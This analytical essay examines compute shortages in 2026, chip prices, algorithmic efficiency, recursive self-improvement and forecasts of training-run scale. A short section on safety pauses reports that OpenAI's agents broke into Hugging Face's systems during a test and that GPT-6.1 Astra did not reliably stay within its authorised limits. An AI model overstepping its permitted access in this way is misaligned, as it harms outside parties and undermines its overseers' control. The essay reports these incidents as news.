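In early 2026, demand for AI agents, especially for programming, grew faster than developers could add chips. Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out* reports that OpenAI's service for software developers processed 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 and 15 billion in late March 2026. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion over about the same period.

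In late March, Anthropic limited how many tokens its users could use between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays. Its service for software developers was available 98.95% of the time in the 90 days to 8 April, which amounts to almost 23 hours of downtime. Customers of such services usually expect about 13 minutes over the same period. Some business customers switched to other developers' models.

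OpenAI closed its video app Sora, partly to free chips for programming and business products. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company was making "very tough trades" and not pursuing some projects because it lacked the compute.

At the same time, the price of renting one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips rose from $2.75 to $4.08 an hour in two months. The cloud company CoreWeave raised its prices by more than 20% and asked smaller customers to commit for three years instead of one. These increases suggest a shortage of computing power, not just developers' choices about how to divide it.

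In May, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceX. Colossus 1 has more than 220,000 GPUs, or about 280,000 H100-equivalents. The combined rent is $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year. Anthropic spent a total of $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*.

Anthropic got chips through the lease much sooner than it could have by building a new data centre, but the lease didn't add to the world's supply. SpaceX gave up capacity that its own AI developers had been using, and still had around 1.1 million H100-equivalents for them in mid-2026. It later agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from October to Google, which already owns more AI computing power than any other company. The price is $920 million a month, or about $11.50 per GPU-hour, almost three times the spring price of a Blackwell chip.

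### Whether demand from users displaced training

Inference, or running models for users, rose from 26% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 to about half in 2025. The company's total computing power grew about 4.5-fold over the year, so the amount available for R&D still roughly tripled. If R&D had kept its 2024 share, it would have had about 1.28 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 instead of about 870,000. Demand from users probably helped rule out a GPT-5 trained with 10²⁷ FLOP.

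Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 14 times that of a year earlier, but the share of its compute spending that went to paying customers fell from at most 44% to at most 27%. Compute spending on R&D and internal use grew about fivefold, while compute spending on paying customers grew 2.3-fold. According to the filing, demand exceeded the available compute throughout.

Serving those customers cost $2.4 billion and brought in $16.3 billion, so Anthropic could almost certainly have earned more in the short run by moving chips from research to users. It limited its users instead, which suggests that research used at least some chips that would otherwise have served them. The evidence is not conclusive, because spending is an imperfect measure of chip use and some of the R&D total paid for Anthropic's staff to use Claude in ordinary work.

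Anthropic's cautious ordering also contributed to the rationing. The company buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware. In an earlier 2026 interview, Patel said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had held back on orders because he feared bankruptcy if revenue grew more slowly than expected. By the time demand rose, others had reserved much of the supply, and Anthropic had to pay the price SpaceX asked.

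Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic to use a shrinking share of their chips to serve users, because better models are worth more to them than immediate profit. He presents this as a minority view. His evidence is that Anthropic kept adding chips over the summer while its revenue grew more slowly than in the spring. Competition or weaker demand could explain the slower growth just as well.

Investors may also resist moving chips from users to research once the companies are public. If a developer with 20 GW could earn $100 billion a year from each gigawatt, it would give up $200 billion in annual revenue by moving a tenth of its chips. Anthropic has committed to spend $518 billion on computing and infrastructure, and it will need income from users to pay for it.

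Developers can protect compute for final training runs more easily than compute for research as a whole, because final runs now use a smaller share of their chips. On Patel's figures, pretraining Mythos used at most about a seventh of the 1.4 GW that Anthropic had at the end of 2025. A company in that position could double the size of its largest run by postponing experiments, without taking any chips from its users. The delay would make later runs harder to choose, because developers use experiments to find out which large runs are worth doing.

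## What more computing power adds to capability

If growth in training compute fell from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year and training methods kept improving at the same pace, AI capabilities would improve about a quarter more slowly. But researchers need computing power to find and test better methods, and some methods help only in large training runs. If training methods also improved more slowly, the slowdown could exceed 40%. Some researchers instead expect that AI systems will soon improve training methods so quickly that growth in compute matters much less.

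### Effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance. If a new method needs a third as much, efficiency has tripled. Most estimates also count the gains from better training data. Effective compute combines efficiency with the size of the run:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP using a method three times as efficient should do as well as a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP using the old method.

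To compare models over long periods, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They gave each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, then fitted these numbers to 1,324 scores:

expected score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 100%, so a model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Because the benchmarks overlap, the scale can rank two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses this method with different units.

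Capability on this index rises roughly with the logarithm of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) puts the slope at about 6.5 points each time compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.718), or about 15 points for a tenfold increase. That is close to the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and its 2026 model Claude Opus 4.8. The slope may be too high, because models with more compute also tend to be newer and to use better methods.

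Now suppose that efficiency triples every year. If training compute grows fivefold, effective compute grows 15-fold, and its logarithm rises by

ln 5 + ln 3 = 2.71

If training compute grows only 2.5-fold, effective compute grows 7.5-fold, and the logarithm rises by

ln 2.5 + ln 3 = 2.01

Progress is then 26% slower. The index gains 13 points a year instead of 18, and a tenfold increase in effective compute takes 14 months instead of 10. The higher growth rate is close to that of training compute up to 2024, and the lower one matches that of recent chip sales.

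### How fast efficiency improves

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a leading image-recognition network of 2012, fell by a factor of 44 by 2019, or about 1.7 a year.

For language models, the usual figure is threefold a year, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). The study covers pretraining from 2012 to 2023. It starts from the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues but lets the effective number of parameters and the effective amount of data grow with the calendar year Y:

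N_eff = N × exp(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × exp(b(Y − Y₀))

The data determine a and b. This setup assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. Economist Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could be up to nine times lower, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Other evidence is closer to the original figure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites a guess of about fourfold by Anthropic's Dario Amodei and a price study that found about threefold.

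Ho and colleagues' scale gives a higher rate, sixfold a year by their main method and 10-fold and 20-fold by two others. Their data run into 2025 and include some of the gains from reinforcement learning and other post-training, which the threefold estimate leaves out.

The highest estimates instead measure how quickly the compute needed to reproduce a capability falls after a developer first reaches it. For each level of capability, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits a line to the models that set a new low for the compute used to reach it. That compute falls 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold in a weighted average.

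Individual lines range from twofold to 30,000-fold, so neither the weighted average nor the median is very reliable. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that the high results came from two models that used a lot of compute for their performance, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Without them, the weighted average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The commenter withdrew that objection but still considered the method unreliable.

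Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier because a follower knows that the goal is achievable and can train on the leader's output, a practice known as distillation. The 16- to 60-fold rates therefore reflect how soon a capability can be copied with little computing power. Multiplying them by the growth of the largest training runs would overstate progress at the frontier.

The table shows how much the slowdown in the example depends on the efficiency estimate. It includes a guess by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who gives an 80% range of 2- to 50-fold.

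| Estimate | What it covers | Efficiency growth per year | Slowdown if compute growth falls from 5-fold to 2.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 26% |
| Ho and colleagues | Mostly pretraining, into 2025 | 6-fold | 20% |
| Epoch AI (Anson Ho's guess) | All training | 10-fold | 18% |
| MIRI, median | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16-fold | 16% |
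| MIRI, weighted average | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 60-fold | 12% |

The last column assumes that efficiency would keep growing at the same rate however slowly compute grew.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

That assumption looks doubtful. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small networks with and without the main innovations of recent years. Most changes to the Transformer's components cut the compute needed by less than half. Together with the Transformer itself, they reduced compute by a factor of 7.9 compared with an LSTM, the older type of network that Transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a factor of 21.7.

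The switch from LSTMs to Transformers behaved differently, because its benefit grew with scale. To reach a modest loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer, and to reach a lower loss it needed 29 times as much. Extending the trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues got these savings:

| Change | Compute saved at 2023 scale |
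|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352-fold |
| Kaplan's balance of size and data to Hoffmann's | 3.7-fold |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

The first two rows account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. For a tiny run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total might be only 20-fold. If so, much of the apparent progress over the years came from applying two ideas to ever larger runs, and developers who stopped scaling up would have missed most of it.

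This also makes a yearly rate of progress hard to define. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows 63% a year, but they are always twice as efficient as dense Transformers.

How much would it matter if compute stopped growing? The usual model multiplies the quality of the algorithms, A, by training compute, T. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with an extreme alternative:

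capability = min(A, T) × T

In this version, better algorithms help only until A reaches T, and then capability stays at T² until the developer gets more compute. The paper also suggests a more hopeful reading of the evidence. Because compute was growing, researchers may have looked for and found methods that suit large runs. With a fixed supply of compute, they might look for methods that make better use of small runs.

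The experiments cannot settle this because the networks had at most 29 million parameters, and the LSTM results in particular must be extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude of compute to reach the scale of 2023. Even with that extrapolation, the total gain is less than the 22,000-fold gain that *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated for 2012 to 2023.

Better data may explain much of the rest of the efficiency gains. If efficiency had grown tenfold a year, it would have grown a million-fold in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, and Epoch AI doubts that changes to the networks alone could explain that. Developers now spend billions of dollars on data. Distillation can also save a lot of compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of the larger BERT model with 3% of its training compute.

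A slowdown in compute growth might reduce gains from data less than gains from architecture, since clean, well-chosen text can help a training run of any size. Distillation also depends on compute, because someone has to train the larger model first.

### Computing power for experiments

Slower growth in compute could also delay the discovery of new methods. Alex Paino, who worked on the pretraining of GPT-4.5, has said that many changes "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Developers find out which ones work by running larger tests.

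Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, take this idea to its limit. In their model, progress in algorithmic efficiency A depends only on past progress and on experimental compute E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and λ measures how much extra compute helps. The growth rate of A eventually settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If compute for experiments and compute for training grow at the same rate, total progress is then proportional to that rate.

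In the earlier example, a fall in compute growth from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year would also cut efficiency growth from threefold to about 1.9-fold a year. Progress would slow by 43%, compared with 26% if efficiency did not depend on compute.

Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. As a check, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where training methods hardly differed. The logarithm of the time horizon rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute over about four orders of magnitude.

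This supports the claim that more compute helps when methods stay the same. It does not test the assumption behind the larger slowdown, that new methods depend only on experimental compute. Whitfill and colleagues get the same result if researchers also contribute, as long as growth in the number of researchers slows in step with growth in compute. A developer could avoid part of the slowdown by hiring researchers faster or by moving chips from serving users to running experiments.

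### Whether research labour can replace compute

A developer short of chips could also get more out of each experiment by thinking harder about which ones to run. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other in this way. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimising company will raise its ratio of compute to labour by σ per cent.

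Suppose that labour and compute count equally in research, and that automated researchers increase labour 100-fold while compute stays fixed. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, is 2, research effort grows about 30-fold. If σ is 0.5, it almost doubles, and no amount of extra labour could more than double it.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They had 27 yearly observations from 2014 to 2024, a period in which compute became much cheaper relative to wages. They tried two versions of the model and got opposite answers:

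| What counts as the compute input | Estimate of σ | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Total research compute | 2.58 | Labour can largely replace compute |
| Number of experiments near the scale of the largest models | −0.10 | Labour cannot replace experiments |

The negative value is impossible in theory, but it is not statistically different from zero. The answers differ because the largest models grew so quickly that an experiment close to the size of a leading model became more expensive, even relative to wages, although each FLOP became cheaper.

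The data are too weak to support a choice between the two. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. That assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments the same every year. The ratio also looks wrong, since Wu's later work with Denain suggests that final training runs took less than a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024.

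A shortage of compute is much less of an obstacle to AI research if small experiments reliably predict the results of large runs. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that small experiments can miss the most valuable changes, which favours the view that a shortage would hold research back. However, AI systems that do research might learn to predict large runs better than people can.

### The case for a software-driven acceleration

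Some researchers expect AI to speed up its own development even without more chips. Better models would find better training methods, which would produce still better models, and the process would accelerate. Developers could run many automated researchers at once, and each gain in efficiency would let them run more on the same hardware.

Whether this happens depends partly on the return to research. If doubling all the research effort so far also doubles efficiency, the return is 1, and a higher value would allow the loop to accelerate. According to Epoch AI, published estimates fall on both sides of 1. Some assume threefold efficiency growth, and a higher rate would raise them. They could also be too high, because they credit research with gains that may have come from larger training runs. Anson Ho doubts there will be an explosive acceleration but gives a 15% chance of a 100,000-fold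 gain in efficiency within a year.

Cunningham and colleagues have tried to work out how close the loop is to sustaining itself. In their simplified condition, progress accelerates with no growth in staff or compute if

return to research × research gain from capability × capability gain from efficiency > 1

If efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year, the return is ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1. The last term is the slope of 6.5 index points. The middle term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, so each extra ECI point must make research about 15% more productive.

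Anthropic's staff reported in a 2026 survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. The benefit was close to zero in early 2025, and the index has since risen 16 points, so the reported gain was about 9% per point (ln 4 ÷ 16). On these numbers, AI progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration.

The margin is thinner than it looks. Keeping growth in research effort at threefold but changing the efficiency estimate gives these thresholds:

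| Efficiency growth per year | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 6-fold | 1.6 | 9.4% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7.3% |

A self-sustaining acceleration in mid-2026 seems unlikely, though the trend is towards one. With tenfold efficiency growth, the reported gain of 9% would be enough to produce it, but people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and technical workers surveyed by METR reported a gain of only 1.4- to twofold, or 2–4% per point. Research effort has probably also grown faster than threefold recently, which would mean a lower return for the same progress. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

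There are also signs that AI research agents get diminishing returns from more spending. In a METR test, agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small public language model. They found inexpensive improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while spending on human researchers continued to produce gains. Agents may do better as models improve, and human programmers had already worked on NanoGPT a lot.

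Even if the loop becomes strong enough, a shortage of compute could stop it. Cunningham and colleagues list training compute and experimental compute as possible bottlenecks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a newer model of the same loop but leaves both bottlenecks to future research.

### Chinese developers with fewer chips

Chinese developers offer a partial natural experiment, because export controls have helped keep their supply of chips far smaller. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, according to estimates in the newsletter ChinaTalk. Yet Chinese models trail American models by only six or seven months.

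Chinese developers may lag less than their computing power would predict in large part because they follow American developers. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the think tank IFP that the gap in compute alone should put them about 13 months behind, and that distillation recovers about six and a half of those months. ChinaTalk concludes that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow. They also benefit from published research, and they can buy training data and practice problems for reinforcement learning at lower prices a few months after American developers do.

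The 13 months are not independent evidence of how much compute matters, because the estimate already assumes that capability depends on compute in the usual way. The formula for effective compute gives almost the same answer. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a developer with a sixteenth of the compute and equally good methods should trail by

ln 16 ÷ ln 15 = 1.02 years

or about 12 months. If efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, effective compute grows 50-fold and the expected lag shrinks to about eight and a half months. Following American developers would then need to explain only about two months.

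Several other things blur the comparison:

- American developers often use their best models internally for months before release, while Chinese developers tend to release quickly. ChinaTalk's author would add two months to the measured lag for this reason.
- The total number of chips is not the size of the largest run, and a company with few chips can devote more of them to training.
- By the same formula, the nearly twofold uncertainty about China's chip stock could change the expected lag by about three months.
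- Differences in staff, data and priorities also affect the lag, and Chinese developers may have found more efficient methods because chips were scarce. ChinaTalk doubts this last explanation, since companies with more compute can run more experiments.

OpenAI and Anthropic now hide their models' full reasoning, which may provide a clearer test of how much following matters. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%. If these measures hold and the lag grows while the compute gap stays the same, following must have mattered a lot. But distillers may find ways around the measures, and users can still see a coding agent's actions.

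Comparing American companies with each other removes the effect of export controls. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI all have large numbers of chips, but Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) judged in the second quarter of 2026 that they trailed OpenAI and Anthropic. This shows that chips alone do not produce the best model, but it does not show that a large gap in compute is harmless. At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind had only about a third more computing power than Anthropic. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, that advantage equals about five weeks of growth, which better data or management could easily outweigh.

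### Hooker's case against scale

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that scale is becoming a poor guide to capability. She points out that small recent models often outperform much larger, older ones, and she credits better data and training techniques.

Capability depends on more than training compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on MMLU exam questions, although the two took about the same training compute, according to Epoch AI. On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, GPT-5 scores 2.65 and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, although GPT-5 probably used less training compute. GPT-4o scores 1.77, only slightly more than its smaller version, GPT-4o mini, which scores 1.66.

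The usual reply to Hooker is that capability at the frontier has not slowed. Ho and colleagues found that the best score rose steadily by about 0.55 units a year (95% range 0.45 to 0.67), and the 16-point rise in the ECI from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8 shows that large gains continued into 2026. This counts against any forecast that progress is about to stall, but it is a weak answer to Hooker because the index does not separate gains due to compute from gains due to better methods. At the slope of 6.5, 16 points correspond to a 12-fold increase in effective compute, all of which could in principle have come from efficiency.

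Hooker compares models of different ages, which shows how much training methods have improved but not whether a larger run with the newest methods would do better still. Comparisons between models trained with the same methods address that question more directly. In the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, more compute kept producing longer time horizons, although the gains leveled off slightly at the top, partly because the larger models had too little training data for their size.

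Benchmarks may also overstate the ability of recent models, since developers train with popular tests in mind. Some of the steady rise in the indices could come from this practice, in which case the real gains, whether from compute or from better methods, would be smaller than the indices suggest.

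## Forecasting when models reach new scales

A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use 400 times as much compute as the largest run with a public estimate. It would happen in spring 2029 if training compute kept growing fivefold a year, and in early 2032 if it grew only as fast as chip sales have recently. Both dates assume that spending keeps rising. If spending levels off around 2028, each further tenfold increase in training compute could take five to seven years.

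### From a growth rate to a date

To turn a hardware limit into a date, a forecaster needs a known run, a growth rate and a target. If training compute grows g-fold a year, the time between a run of size C₀ and one of size C is

t = ln(C ÷ C₀) ÷ ln g

Epoch AI puts the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4 of July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would exceed GPT-4's about 10,000-fold, roughly as much as GPT-4's exceeded GPT-2's. At fivefold growth, the wait is

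ln 400 ÷ ln 5 = 5.99 ÷ 1.61 = 3.7 years

The table gives the dates for other growth rates.

| Growth per year | What it would reflect | 10²⁸ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | The trend in leading language models since 2020 | mid-2027 | spring 2029 |
| 4-fold | The longer trend that Epoch AI used in 2024 | autumn 2027 | late 2029 |
| 3-fold | Slightly less than recent growth in the largest single data centre | spring 2028 | end of 2030 |
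| 2.5-fold | Recent growth in chip sales | autumn 2028 | early 2032 |

The first and last rows can both be right for a while, because the largest run can grow faster than the chip supply by taking a bigger share of it. If the run grows fivefold a year and the supply 2.5-fold, that share doubles every year. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in 2025, estimates that a leading run used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing power. After 3.7 years at that rate, a leading run would use about a third. By comparison, at the end of 2025 OpenAI used only about 11% of the world's operating chips for all its work.

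Fivefold growth until 2029 therefore requires one developer to gain a much larger share of the supply and put most of it into a single training run. Longer runs or a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic would reduce the share needed. Growth between 2.5-fold and fourfold seems more likely.

### The unknown size of the largest runs in 2026

The starting point for these forecasts is also uncertain, because no developer has published the training compute of a leading closed model from 2026. In mid-2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run.

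Outsiders have to estimate training compute from indirect evidence. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* starts from Anthropic's comments that training cost a few tens of millions of dollars, which gives a ninefold range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is based largely on comparisons with other models, and Epoch AI labels it speculative.

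*Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, gives an informal estimate of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a leading model in 2026, "probably Mythos 5". Dylan Patel's figures for the power and duration of Mythos's pretraining suggest at most about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 16 bits, or perhaps twice that at 8 bits. The two estimates may be for different versions of the model, and neither comes from Anthropic.

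The disagreement matters for the forecast. Counting from spring 2026, these are the dates for 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP:

| Largest run in spring 2026 | 5-fold growth | 2.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | mid-2029 | late 2031 |
| 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | spring 2030 | spring 2033 |

If the higher estimate is right, the largest training run grew about 3.3-fold a year after Grok 4. If the lower one is right, Mythos's training run was smaller than Grok 4's, though another developer may have done a larger one. Public data cannot show whether growth slowed in 2026.

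The same gap makes some published forecasts hard to check. Epoch AI's *Model counts* projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. It counts only models whose compute Epoch AI can estimate, so a low count could mean fewer large runs or more secrecy.

### Runs that stopped for safety reasons

Some training in 2026 stopped for reasons unrelated to hardware. OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks that summer after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reported that it also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

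In late September OpenAI halted other training of its most capable models after further incidents involving its agents. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, Reuters reported. That model already existed, so its absence from the market is not evidence about chip supply.

These pauses were choices, and they affect a forecast differently than a shortage does. A two-week pause delays every later date by about two weeks. A fall in growth from fivefold to 2.5-fold delays the 2 × 10²⁹ run by almost three years, and more distant targets by even longer. A paused run also frees its chips for other work.

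The pauses do not seem to have delayed new models for long. By 17 November Epoch AI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2, although developers could have built both on pretraining finished before the pauses. A forecaster who saw no larger training run in late 2026 would still need to rule out a safety pause before concluding that hardware was the limit.

### Epoch AI's forecast for 2030

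In 2024 Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It estimated the largest training run that each of four possible constraints would allow, and concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible.

| Constraint | Supply available to one run by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 1 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
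| Power across several sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

Power was the tightest constraint, followed by chips. The largest Llama 3 run needed about 27 MW, and a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is about 5,000 times as large. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24:

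27 MW × 5,000 ÷ 24 ≈ 6 GW

To see whether a company could get that much power, Epoch AI projected that American data centres would have 90 GW of capacity by 2030 and that uses other than AI would take 60 GW. If the largest AI company had a third of the remaining 30 GW and put 80% of its share into one training run, that run would have about 8 GW.

The assumption about run length looks weak. *AI in 2030* cites reports that leading runs have settled at around two months, slightly shorter than Llama's 72 days. If runs do not get longer, training would need about 17 GW, twice Epoch AI's central estimate of what one company could use. That is still within Epoch AI's range for several sites, but it makes the forecast date less certain.

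The data estimate has the widest range. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text, about 30 times the largest known training datasets of the time. At 20 tokens per parameter, this would be enough for a training run of about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Images and video might add 400 trillion tokens, if training on them improves the abilities developers care about. Models can also generate training data. Epoch AI guessed that using such data would roughly double the compute needed for a given result, and left it out of the range.

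The 2024 forecast was about what would be technically feasible. Epoch AI left largely open whether anyone would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on such a run.

*AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, went further and predicted that growth of four- to fivefold a year would probably continue. It projected that the largest models of 2030 would use about 10²⁹ FLOP, half the earlier figure, on clusters costing around $200 billion. The report describes this as 1,000 times the compute of leading models, but it is 200 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

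It named investment as the largest uncertainty. Companies' spending plans fitted the trend until 2028, and the revenue of leading developers had been tripling every year. If that growth continued, revenue would pass hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030, enough to make such clusters conceivable.

### How the forecasts have fared

Simple extrapolation has a decent record. According to *AI in 2030*, extending the 2020 trend would have predicted the largest training run of 2024 with reasonable accuracy. The largest known run then grew from about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024 to 5 × 10²⁶ with Grok 4, well ahead of the trend of fourfold growth. No larger figure has been published since, so the known record has moved back towards the trend.

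Epoch AI's 2024 forecast has been fairly accurate on chips so far. Epoch expected the number produced to grow by 30–100% a year and the speed of new chips by 44%, so that their combined computing power would grow 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year. Sales have since grown about 2.5-fold a year. Memory makers' warnings about 2027 apply to the next part of the forecast, which can't be checked yet.

The power forecast now looks cautious. Epoch AI thought campuses of 1 to 5 GW were likely by 2030, and Colossus 2 passed 1.2 GW of IT power in November 2026. Epoch AI later estimated 30–80 GW for all American AI data centres in 2030, compared with 30 GW in the 2024 analysis.

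The largest sites do not grow smoothly, however. In posts collected in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, Epoch AI predicted that no data centre would be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It expected a return to the trend by early 2028, when several larger sites should open. A developer that wants to train on a single site may therefore have to wait about a year for a clear increase in scale, even if worldwide chip sales keep growing. Observers could easily mistake this gap for the start of a lasting slowdown.

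### The case for a slowdown after 2028

Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay posted on LessWrong, argues that the present pace depends on rapidly rising budgets. He compares the systems available for training leading models:

| Year | System | Speed (FLOP per second, 16-bit) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100s | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | – |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 1 × 10²⁰ | $4–5 billion |
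| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips | 1.1 × 10²¹ | $22–28 billion |

Speed grew about 3.55-fold a year, while the cost of a system grew 2.35-fold a year between 2024 and 2026. If costs kept rising at that rate, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considers the 2028 figure plausible but the 2030 figure unaffordable unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then.

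Once budgets stop growing, compute grows only as fast as chips get cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year. Nesov expects a 2,000-fold increase in the speed of training systems between 2022 and 2028. At 1.4-fold a year, the next 2,000-fold increase would take another 22 years, until about 2050.

The effect on the target of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is smaller than this suggests. Nesov estimates that the $140 billion system could train a model with about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. At 1.4-fold growth a year, the fourfold increase needed to reach the target would take about four years, so that run would come around 2033. The run after that would be delayed far more, because another tenfold increase would take almost seven years.

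Spending has so far kept up with Nesov's trend. Epoch AI projects that Colossus 2 will have cost $58 billion by early 2027, about what the trend implies for that year. The five largest American builders planned more than $750 billion of capital spending for 2026, so a single $140 billion system in 2028 no longer looks extravagant. But a $770 billion system would cost one developer more than all five companies planned to spend in 2026. Nesov may have placed the ceiling a year or two too early, but developers would find it hard to avoid a similar ceiling without enormous revenue.

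In the comments under the essay, one reader argued that 1.4-fold growth was too slow, because chip production would keep expanding and chipmakers' profit margins would fall. Nesov replied that lower margins would shorten the 22 years by less than three. He accepted that companies would keep growing slowly with the economy, and the two settled on about 1.55-fold a year, which would bring the second 2,000-fold increase forward to about 2045. Another reader pointed out that growth could instead be slower, since flat chip sales would also leave chipmakers with less money to design better chips.

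One commenter expected that if compute growth slowed greatly by 2029, the effect on AI progress would become obvious only around 2031 or 2032, because developers need time to learn how to use the hardware they already have.

### Whether data and reinforcement learning can fill the gap

Nesov adds two reasons why further compute might also be less useful. The first is a shortage of text. Mixture-of-experts networks need more training tokens per active parameter than dense ones, perhaps 240 for a network that uses one in 32 of its experts. At that ratio, a run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP would need 400 trillion tokens and one of 5 × 10²⁸ would need 1,400 trillion. The largest datasets developers had disclosed in 2025 held 36 to 40 trillion tokens.

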